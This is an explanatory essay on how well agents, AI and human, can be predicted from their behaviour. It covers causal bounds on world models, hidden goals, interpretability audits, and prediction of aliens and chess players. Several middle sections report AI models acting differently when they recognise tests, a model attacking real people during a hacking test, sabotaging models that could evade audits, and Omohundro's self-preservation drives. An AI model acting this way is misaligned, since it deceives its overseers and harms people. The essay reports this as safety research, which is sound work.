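Bellot and colleagues generously assume that the observer has unlimited records of an agent's decisions and their results in one environment, and that the agent has tried every decision often enough to reveal its usual effects. They also assume that the observer can see the agent's utility Y, a number from 0 to 1 for how well things turned out, and knows that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. The observer therefore already knows both the planner and the reward function, which removes the ambiguity between motives and biases.

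The remaining assumption is "grounding". An agent is grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct. This assumption is reasonable for an AI that learned by trial and error in the same environment, but it does not establish what the agent believes about other environments.

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's world model as a structural causal model. This is a list of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. To predict the effect of forcing a variable Z to take the value z, written do(z), one replaces the rule for Z with that value and leaves the other rules alone. Forcing a value is different from observing it. Someone who sees a barometer fall can expect rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause any. The agent only has to behave as if it contained such a list.

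The agent's preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the difference in expected utility after the change, according to its own world model:

Δ = E[Y | do(z), d] − E[Y | do(z), d*].

The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, but can find the lowest value of Δ among all the world models that fit the records. If that value is above zero, the agent must prefer d to d*, so it won't choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

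### A medical AI with two possible world models

A hypothetical AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. In the records, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1.

The table shows two world models the AI might have. Both include five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody has measured.

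| Patient type | Normal blood pressure | Cured by, without the second drug | Cured by, with the second drug (Model 1) | Cured by, with the second drug (Model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

Under Model 1, A would cure 20% of the patients who take the second drug and B would cure 80%, so the AI would keep prescribing B. Under Model 2, A would cure 80% and B only 40%, so the AI would switch to A. Both models make the same predictions about patients who don't take the second drug, so no amount of data on those patients can show which model the AI has.

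Patients of types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Every world model that fits the records must therefore make the same predictions for them. B cures both types and A cures only type 4. A world model that fits the records can predict anything for the other 60%.

In the worst case for B, it cures none of that 60% and A cures all of them. B then cures 40% of all patients and A cures 80%, so the lowest possible advantage of B over A is

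0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

In the worst case for A, the same reasoning gives

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Since both numbers are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. B's advantage over A could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any records.

Theorem 1 of the paper turns this reasoning into a general test. It also allows for a context c, meaning whatever the agent can see about a case when it decides. Among the recorded cases with decision d, let s(d) be the share in which Z already had the value z and the context was c, let m(d) be the average utility in those cases, and let u(d) be the share in which Z had any other value. After the change, the lowest expected utility that d could have is

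L(d) = m(d) × s(d) / (s(d) + u(d)),

and the highest that d* could have is

H(d*) = (m(d*) × s(d*) + u(d*)) / (s(d*) + u(d*)).

By the theorem, the agent is weakly predictable if and only if L(d) − H(d*) > 0 for some pair of decisions. If no pair meets this condition, then for any two decisions there are two world models that fit the records but rank the decisions in opposite orders. Strong predictability requires one decision to beat every other by this test. When there is no context, as in the medical example, both denominators equal 1 and the test reduces to the calculation above.

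u(d) is the share of cases that give no information about the new situation, so predictions are better when the change gives everyone a condition that was already common. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and B cured 80% of them while A cured 50%. B would then cure at least 72% of patients on the second drug, and A at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would prescribe B.

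These worst-case bounds count every world model that fits the records, however strange. In Model 1, for example, the second drug makes treatment B fail for type 2 patients and work for types 3 and 5. A doctor might consider this much less likely than some other model. An observer with a prior over world models could therefore predict more than the theorem guarantees, but the prior has to describe what the AI is likely to believe, which may differ from what is true of the patients.

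### What makes the agent more or less predictable

Observing the AI in more environments can tighten the bounds for its decisions. Suppose a change will fix both blood pressure and diet, and the observer has records of the AI's work in a trial that fixed only blood pressure. If the AI is grounded in the trial as well, Theorem 2 lets the observer calculate the bounds for each decision from whichever environment gives the tighter ones, so adding the trial never loosens them.

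An assumption about causes can also help. If the patients who already have a blood pressure of 1 don't differ from the others in any way that affects their recovery, their results apply to everyone. B cures all of them and A cures half, so an AI that shared this assumption would prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version, in which the assumption holds only among patients who are alike in some measured respect, also tightens the bounds.

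Other changes make prediction harder. Theorem 3 shows that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Theorem 4 covers the case where both the AI and the observer know how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population, which makes past behaviour somewhat informative again. The bounds also loosen if the AI's beliefs are slightly wrong, or if it has learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the one in the records. The table gives the results for the medical AI.

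| Situation | Lowest advantage of B over A | Lowest advantage of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug sets blood pressure to 1, AI's beliefs are correct | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Same as the first row, but the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time that a patient has recovered | −0.64 | −0.82 |
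| 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict. If it reliably chooses the better decision only when the advantage exceeds some threshold λ, the observer has to show that L(d) − H(d*) > λ to predict d.

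Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even when the environment stays the same. Suppose an AI's decisions give one group of patients an average utility of 0.7, and a regulator wants to know whether the AI believes the same patients would have done better if they had belonged to another group. Theorem 5 shows that the AI might believe their average would have been anything from 0 to 1. Its behaviour therefore can't show either that it intends to be unfair or that it is close to being fair. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to infer. From the cure rates of 40% and 60%, the observer can work out that the AI believes the share of all patients whom A would cure but B would not is between 0 and 40%.

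### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models*, from the same year, seems to contradict all this. The paper, which shares three of its four authors with the paper on limits, proves that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's policy without access to the agent's internal workings. The observer must, however, be able to give the agent many different goals and see how it responds.

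Suppose a delivery robot knows that a lift door opens 70% of the time when it presses the button. The observer tells the robot to press the button 100 times and lets it choose one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. When r is small, the robot does best to choose "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r reaches 70, because that result is then more likely. By varying r and noting where the robot switches, the observer learns that the robot puts the probability at about 70%.

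The robot doesn't have to be very good at its job. Let n be the number of successive steps in the longest goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action has a particular result, the observer's estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

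With P = 0.7 and n = 100, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that does half as well. The method also worked in experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

However, an agent that only pursues immediate results reveals nothing in this way. To open a door on the next step, it only needs to know which button is most likely to work, not how likely each one is to work. Agents that choose partly at random do reveal a world model, but a less accurate one, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

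The results are compatible because they concern different parts of a world model. The lift method recovers the probabilities of what follows each of the agent's own actions, in an environment where the agent is already competent. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer already knows these probabilities. Models 1 and 2 of the medical AI give the same probabilities for everything that follows from prescribing A or B to the original patients, so the method couldn't tell them apart. It could if the AI had been able to prescribe the second drug itself, because the drug's effects would then be among the results of the AI's own actions. The method also requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, whereas the two medical models differ on types of patient that nobody can see.

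*General agents contain world models* draws the same distinction. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The dealer, for example, can plan around the fact that crowds and high prices go together. But to adapt to a change that affects only one of them, such as the festival, the dealer has to know whether one causes the other. The paper cites an earlier proof that any agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned these causal relations. An observer could therefore learn much more from how the dealer copes with festivals, roadworks and bad weather than from another year of quiet Sundays.

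The lift method normally recovers how the world actually works, because it assumes that the agent succeeds. If the observer assumes only that the agent plans consistently with its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, even if they are false. The agent's beliefs are more useful for predicting its behaviour, but recovering them requires the agent to pursue hundreds of artificial goals, and few human sellers would agree to do that so a buyer could learn what they believe.

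### Agents that behave differently when observed

For an agent that conceals its goals, the new situation is one in which nobody is watching. A program might sell cars honestly whenever a customer seems to be an inspector. Its record with inspectors would be the same as that of a program that is always honest. If z means that nobody is watching, Theorem 1 implies that as the share of such cases in the records approaches zero, the lowest possible advantage of any decision over any other approaches −1, as if there were no records at all.

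*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. The tests are meant to find out whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Each hypothesis θ about the model's alignment implies a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the model gives response a after conversation h when it has noticed a hint z about whether it is being tested. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they give the same probability to every set of results the tests could produce. A model that passes every test might be aligned, or it might comply only when z suggests a test.

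The problem can arise even if the hint is unreliable and the model isn't scheming. A model that has simply learned habits that depend on the usual format of tests would cause the same problem. With only ordinary training on examples, Santos-Grueiro got a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly indicated a test and to behave differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly.

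The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that a model may respond to signs of a test, so evidence about whether real models notice such signs matters more. Real models often do notice them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company Anthropic translated the internal activity of its language model Claude into text and found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) quotes a later Anthropic report in which similar readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of one model's safety transcripts. But cheema objects that the report includes little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which an observer would need to know to predict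 the model outside the tests.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking a model what it believes is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do.

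An agent's behaviour can be enough to reveal its motives when it doesn't conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. A human auditor examined these three and two harmless versions, using about 2,100 test conversations per audit from an automated system, and correctly classified all five within two hours. The automated system alone caught only one saboteur, because its overall summaries and averages obscured the incriminating examples. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur that recognised tests might behave well during the audit and escape detection.

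Such a saboteur can respond only to differences it can detect. If the tests looked exactly like normal use, its behaviour in them would be representative.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Someone who has an agent's code can run a copy of it in the new situation. The hospital could give the medical AI descriptions of patients who take the second drug and see what it prescribes. Simulation works whichever world model the AI has, which is an advantage over reasoning from inferred goals and beliefs. But the hospital must think of the situation beforehand, and if the AI might be concealing something, it must not be able to tell from the descriptions that it is being tested.

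An observer can also look for the beliefs and goals directly. Language models represent the text they process as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The copies improve together, because a description that leaves out important information leads to a poor reconstruction.

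The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded from slight and misleading clues that the user's first language was Russian. In one case the researchers suspected that the word "vodka" was the clue, but the model still answered in Russian after they replaced it with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The researchers could explain the behaviour better from the model's activations and training history together than from its conversations alone.

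In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the model's activations and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because they used a belief found inside the model to predict how its behaviour would change.

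Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Automated auditors that could read the method's descriptions identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had produced it. Auditors with other tools for examining activations succeeded in less than 3%.

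The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur at several points in the text. They also checked whether signs of test awareness varied as expected, and found fewer when they made the tests more realistic.

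Searching behaviour more widely sometimes works at least as well as examining activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and each trained not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write the openings of many different texts, which the model then continued outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess presumably had less effect.

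The benefit of the tools for examining activations depended on how the models had learned their hidden behaviours. The tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned the behaviours from documents describing them and had received the less thorough training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed even when a tool had produced useful evidence, because it didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion.

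Another difficulty is that a model's activations mostly reflect what it is doing at the moment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that had learned to keep a secret, such as a particular word. Researchers could sometimes extract the secret from a model's activations even though the model never said it. But when they asked for it directly, the model could often refuse without using the secret, so the activations didn't contain it. An observer may therefore have to put an agent in a situation where a hidden goal affects its decisions before finding any trace of that goal in its activations.

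A buyer can't examine a human seller in this way, or run a copy of one to see how the seller would act next Sunday with the showroom full. A year of this dealer's own prices couldn't show the buyer what the dealer will do during the festival either. But the buyer can get a reasonable idea from knowing how most dealers think about crowds and prices.

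## What can be learned from little or no observation

A buyer who guesses how a dealer will behave during the festival relies on knowledge of other dealers instead of observations of this one. In *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story written to make an argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a good enough reasoner could learn a surprising amount from very few observations.

### A message from the stars

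In the story, stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second as seen from Earth. The people on this Earth have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and nearly all their best minds study the pattern. After a month and a half they have received 4,194,304 bits, each recording whether a star brightened or dimmed. The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. According to the leading theory, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To test theories, brilliant students who have never seen the data study the first 32 rows and try to predict the other 224. A new grid arrives every ten years, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

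Thousands of years later, people realise that the pictures show creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude from the simplicity of the lesson that the senders aren't very bright. They work out how such creatures might have evolved, guess at their psychology, and eventually manipulate them.

The argument behind the story has two premises and a conclusion:

- Observations contain far more information than people extract from them.
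- A faster and better reasoner would extract more of it.
- So such a reasoner could learn from a few observations what takes people years of research.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that a finite amount of data can support only so many conclusions, but sees no reason to think people are near that limit.

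The story isn't evidence for this, because its author decided that the data had a pattern and that the guesses about the senders were right. The two premises are still plausible, but the conclusion is less secure, since the information in an observation may not be about what the reasoner wants to know.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal presses this objection in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal agrees that the first few frames would reveal a lot, perhaps including that objects have three dimensions, but argues that each new frame adds less, and that frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

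The frames also fit many theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert the same pull on everything. Newton's theory that masses attract each other requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton's theory, because the apples don't visibly move towards each other. Their mutual attraction at half a metre is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze, and measuring such forces took specially built equipment. titotal then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics software that contained no theory of gravity.

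A few images may not be enough to pick out general relativity, even though they contain millions of bits and its equations are short. A hypothesis also has to describe the camera, the apple and the planet. And if two theories predict the same pixels, more pixels of the same kind can't help anyone choose between them, however clever the observer is.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that the reasoner would think of the right theory, while titotal mainly attacks the stronger claim that it would consider the theory probable. Similarly, after one offer, a very clever buyer might think of every motive a seller could have without knowing which was the real one. Cleverness would help more with the next step, finding a question or counter-offer that sellers with different motives would respond to differently.

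### Thirty-three bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Evidence that leaves only a fraction f of the possibilities supplies −log₂ f bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes

log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9 bits,

so 33 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough.

A few ordinary facts supply these bits. Learning that the seller lives in a particular town of 80,000 people provides 16.6 bits. The day and month of the seller's birth add 8.5 bits and the seller's sex adds one more, which leaves about 110 people. The year of birth usually reduces this to one or two. Bits add up like this only when the facts are independent. The seller's star sign, for example, adds nothing once the buyer knows the birthday.

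Yudkowsky writes in *That Alien Message* that, in theory, one more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. A lucky answer can eliminate more. If one person in a thousand is a retired racing driver, learning that the seller is one supplies about 10 bits. But asking whether the seller is one yields only about 0.01 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no.

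Identifying someone isn't enough to predict what they will do. A buyer can't work out the lowest price a seller would accept from the seller's name and date of birth. Those details help only if someone has already written down what the buyer wants to know, where the buyer can look it up.

Predicting a person's answers to 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions takes 100 bits of information if each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An observer who already had a list of all 8 billion people's answers would need only 33 bits to find this person's entry, because the list would supply the answers. The list would contain 800 billion bits.

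### What a good prior is worth

Nobody has such a list, but knowing what people have in common can do some of the same work. Suppose that on each of the 100 questions, 95% of people give the usual answer. An observer who knows the usual answers will get about 95 of them right for a complete stranger. If people depart from the usual answers independently from one question to the next, the information still missing is

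100 × [−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05] ≈ 29 bits,

instead of 100.

A prior can also replace data when the buyer is estimating a price. Suppose sellers of this model have an average floor of $8,000, and individual floors typically differ from it by $500. The buyer can also estimate this seller's floor from a chance remark, with a typical error of $1,000. Averaging the estimates from n independent remarks reduces the typical error to 1,000/√n dollars, so someone who knew nothing about cars or people would need four remarks to know as much as an experienced buyer knows before the conversation starts. If the first remark suggests a floor of $9,000, the experienced buyer should give the average four times as much weight as the remark, and estimate $8,200.

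The same prior is a handicap if the seller is unusual. If the car belonged to the seller's late father, the seller might really refuse to go below $12,000, and the experienced buyer will take longer to realise this than someone with no expectations.

An observer of an alien mind has no average to start from. In Language Log's *Alien Encounter at Penn* (2016), a linguist whose colleagues had suggested communicating with aliens by methods that work between humans warns that aliens may produce and interpret signals in ways that experience with people doesn't prepare us for. The people in Yudkowsky's story rely on evolutionary theory instead, but their conclusions about the senders depend on a chain of guesses. In a chain of five guesses, each 80% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, all five are right only about a third of the time.

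### How much better prediction could get

Even an AI with a mind very unlike a human one is better placed to predict people than someone trying to predict aliens. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that forums, e-mail lists and videos contain vast records of people dealing with each other. An AI could predict what someone in a record will do next, then check the prediction against what they did. Chess players practise in a similar way, by guessing a grandmaster's next move before looking it up.

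Sotala's evidence about how far prediction could improve comes mostly from human experts. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away. One of their main techniques was to think of many ways an event could happen. For example, when asked whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, one superforecaster first checked that it would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including somebody planting it after Arafat's death.

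People can keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how something will unfold, according to research that Sotala cites. An AI might handle thousands. In one of Sotala's examples, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. Adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might have corrected this.

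However, Sotala thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than their rivals did. Choosing the right factors may matter more than adding more of them, which would make it more feasible to predict people without simulating them in detail.

Better reasoning also needs informative evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call a field "high-validity" if visible cues are reliably related to what happens next. Firefighting is such a field, but long-range political forecasting is not, and experts in one long study did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala replies that validity partly depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and individuals' behaviour may become more predictable in the same way.

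### Errors that grow with time

Even the best weather forecasters lose accuracy as they look further ahead, because small errors in today's measurements keep growing. If an error doubles every d days, it stays within tolerable limits for

T = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

days. With d = 2, making the measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argues that beyond some horizon uncertainty dominates and further computing power doesn't help.

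Errors can also accumulate in a negotiation, though not necessarily as fast. Suppose a buyer's AI has a 95% chance of predicting each of the seller's replies if it predicted all the earlier ones correctly. Its chance of predicting 20 replies in a row is 36%. If its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, that chance rises to 82%, and it can predict about five times as many replies before the chance drops back to 36%. A similar improvement helps a weather forecaster much less.

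An agent's goals can stop some prediction errors from growing. For example, a seller who has to get rid of a car by Saturday will make up for a missed call or a rude customer.

Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction are real but probably don't restrict AI very much, since nothing suggests that human abilities are close to them. This is reasonable as a general claim about AI's abilities, but it doesn't show that there is much more to learn about a particular seller from three offers and a remark.

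### Agents that nobody can observe

An observer may have no data about an agent, perhaps because the agent is too far away for any signal to arrive. The observer can still reason about the agent from what almost any capable agent would find useful and from the processes that produce agents.

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable AIs would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources, whatever they ultimately wanted. These aims are called instrumental goals, because the agent pursues them as a means to something else. Omohundro's prediction is one of five that Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analyse in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he also argued that almost any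 level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so knowing that an agent is intelligent doesn't reveal what it ultimately wants.

Suppose an agent has one of 100 equally likely goals, and 95 of them are easier to achieve with more energy. An observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has can be 95% sure that more energy would be useful to it. The agent may still leave the energy alone if getting it is too hard or would provoke a rival. The observer also can't tell what the agent would use the energy for.

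The prediction also depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Agents get their goals from evolution, training or design, which make some goals more likely than others. A designer could build an AI that wanted only to finish one small task and then switch itself off, and most of Omohundro's tendencies wouldn't apply to it.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, infers what agents value from the processes that produce them. Almost all intelligent beings in the universe presumably evolved or descend from beings that did, counting AIs as descendants of their builders. Oesterheld proposes starting with human values and asking which ones biological and cultural evolution would also tend to produce elsewhere. Many extraterrestrials probably care about others who can return a favour, but few will care about the Bible or the United States. This is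 similar to predicting a stranger from knowledge of people in general, but the observer has studied only one intelligent species.

### Cooperating without contact

Oesterheld wants to estimate the values of distant beings because we might be able to cooperate with them without ever making contact. The idea comes from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates earns each of the others $2, while a player who defects gets $5. Everyone gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But players who know that they think alike can expect to make the same choice, and Hofstadter took this as a reason to cooperate.

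Many philosophers reject this reasoning. If it works, though, it might also apply to agents in distant parts of the universe who think alike but want different things. Each could do some good by the others' standards, and take its own decision to do so as evidence that they are doing the same. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions (another name for reward functions):

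u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

An agent can estimate this sum without knowing anything about particular individuals. If every agent's utility has the same scale and weight, the average benefit of an action is

Σ (share of agents with values v) × (benefit according to v),

where the sum runs over the different sets of values. Suppose project A is worth 1 unit to 60% of agents, project B is worth 4 units to another 10%, and neither matters to the rest. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A is the better choice. Copying any of these agents would be impossible without data about them, and the calculation doesn't require it. But the shares have to be roughly right. If 20% of agents valued project B, its score would be 0.8 and it would be the better choice.

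An agent that misjudges one species' values may still benefit another species. Oesterheld explains that this depends on how values are distributed. If existing values are close together, a slightly wrong guess will usually suit some species, but if they form small clusters with wide gaps between them, it may suit none.

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, also considers agents that never meet. He offers a fallback for engineers who don't know how to give a superintelligent AI human values. They could make it want to do what AIs built by other civilisations would like, in the hope that some of those AIs care about beings like us. In one version, the AI wants each of the others to create a "cookie", an object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular data file, and does what they want in return. The others have to guess what the file contains.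 Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could easily make 10²⁴ guesses, but that makes up for only about 80 bits of missing information. The superintelligence would have to work out the rest by reasoning about what the engineers were likely to choose.

The engineers would want to know what share of alien AIs are friendly to beings like us, and whether some recognisable group is friendlier than the rest. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that AIs developed from simulated brains might be friendlier. If so, the engineers could restrict the trade to those AIs.

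Human DNA wouldn't work as the cookie for attracting AIs built by species like ours. In a small universe, probably no other species has our DNA. In a very large one, some do, but so many other civilisations are using their own DNA that almost any sequence an alien AI tried would match what one of them wanted. Producing the human sequence would therefore not show that an AI came from a species like ours.

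### Objections to the estimates

Humanity is the only known intelligent species that builds technology, and the observers are human. They can easily invent an evolutionary explanation for almost any human value and then assume that aliens share it, a danger Oesterheld acknowledges. Nobody can check these conclusions either. In the research on expertise that Sotala reviews, people don't get better at judgements when they never find out whether they were right.

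Errors also multiply when an estimate combines several guesses. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, 1% of alien AIs have any human-friendly values, and those values get 1% of the weight in their decisions, so human-friendly values have one part in 10,000 of the total influence. If both guesses are ten times too high, the share is one part in a million. Bostrom says that estimates of how common alien AIs are vary by many orders of magnitude. He suggests that the engineers' AI could care only about cookies made by a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, so that it wouldn't need to know the total number of AIs.

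Oesterheld also discusses Yudkowsky's concern that leaving out one small part of a set of values may ruin the result. A mind that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay the same perfect experience forever. A rough estimate of alien values might then be almost useless for helping aliens. Oesterheld thinks this is exaggerated, because endless repeated happiness would still be much better than a world full of suffering.

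Some of Oesterheld's critics say that with so much uncertainty, people should pursue their own values. Oesterheld replies that people don't know how common their own values are in the universe either, and that values vary a lot even on Earth. This is a good reason not to assume that one's own values are the most common, but it leaves open which values are more common. Many values also have opponents, so helping one side harms the other. Oesterheld therefore favours aims that a wide range of agents would probably support, such as ensuring that future AIs, which may be much better at estimating alien values, are willing to cooperate in this way.

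## How well individual people can be predicted

Researchers can check predictions about people, unlike guesses about what distant aliens value. They have had programs predict individuals' chess moves, survey answers and choices in psychology experiments, then measured how often the programs were right.

### Chess moves

Being good at a task isn't enough to predict how other people will do it. Computers have played chess better than any human for about 20 years, but Maia, a program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released in 2020, matched human moves more often than engines that could easily beat it. Maia had learned from online games which moves, including blunders, a person of a given rating tends to play, while the engines look for the best move.

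*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, the latest successor to the chess program Maia. It predicts a player's next move from the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from fast games on the website Lichess, it was right 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and everything after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, when moves become more erratic.

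Monroe and colleagues also put the same network design into Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, and raised its strength by more than 100 Elo points. One design can learn either to play well or to predict people, depending on whose games it learns from. Searching through possible future moves makes engines much stronger but hardly helps them predict people. An earlier program called Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without searching and 55.9% with it.

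Larger versions of Maia-3 predict chess players' moves more accurately, but each increase in size has helped less. Accuracy was 55.4% with 5 million parameters, 56.6% with 23 million and 57.1% with 79 million. This may mean the program is approaching a limit, but nobody knows where that limit is. Players rarely reach the same middlegame position twice, so researchers can't measure how often a player would repeat a move. Some of the 43% of moves that Maia-3 gets wrong must be due to chance, and some may depend on information it isn't given, such as who is playing.

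Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, tested how much it helps to know the player. Adapting Maia to one person used to take about 5,000 of that person's games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. With 1,000 games, the adapted program was worse than the ordinary one. Tang and colleagues' program, Maia4All, needs only 20. It first learns the styles of a varied group of players with long records. For a new player, it finds the most similar member of this group, starts from that member's style, and adjusts it to fit the 20 games. Its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. (Maia4All builds on an older program than Maia-3 and uses different test games, so its percentages aren't comparable with the 57.1%.)

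Identifying someone is often much easier than predicting their next move. That could explain why the gain is only about two points, even though programs can reliably identify a player from just a few games, according to earlier research that Monroe and colleagues cite. Suppose two players repeatedly choose between an aggressive move and a quiet one. One chooses the aggressive move 55% of the time and the other 45%. Knowing which player it is allows only 55% accuracy in predicting each choice. Over 400 choices, though, the first player will make about 220 aggressive moves and the second about 180, so checking whether the total is above or below 200 identifies the player about 98% of the time.

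### Survey answers

Chess records show what people did but little about who they are. Park and colleagues instead collected detailed information about 1,052 people and then predicted their answers to new questions. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their childhood, work, money, family and politics, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality questionnaire, and took part in several experiments.

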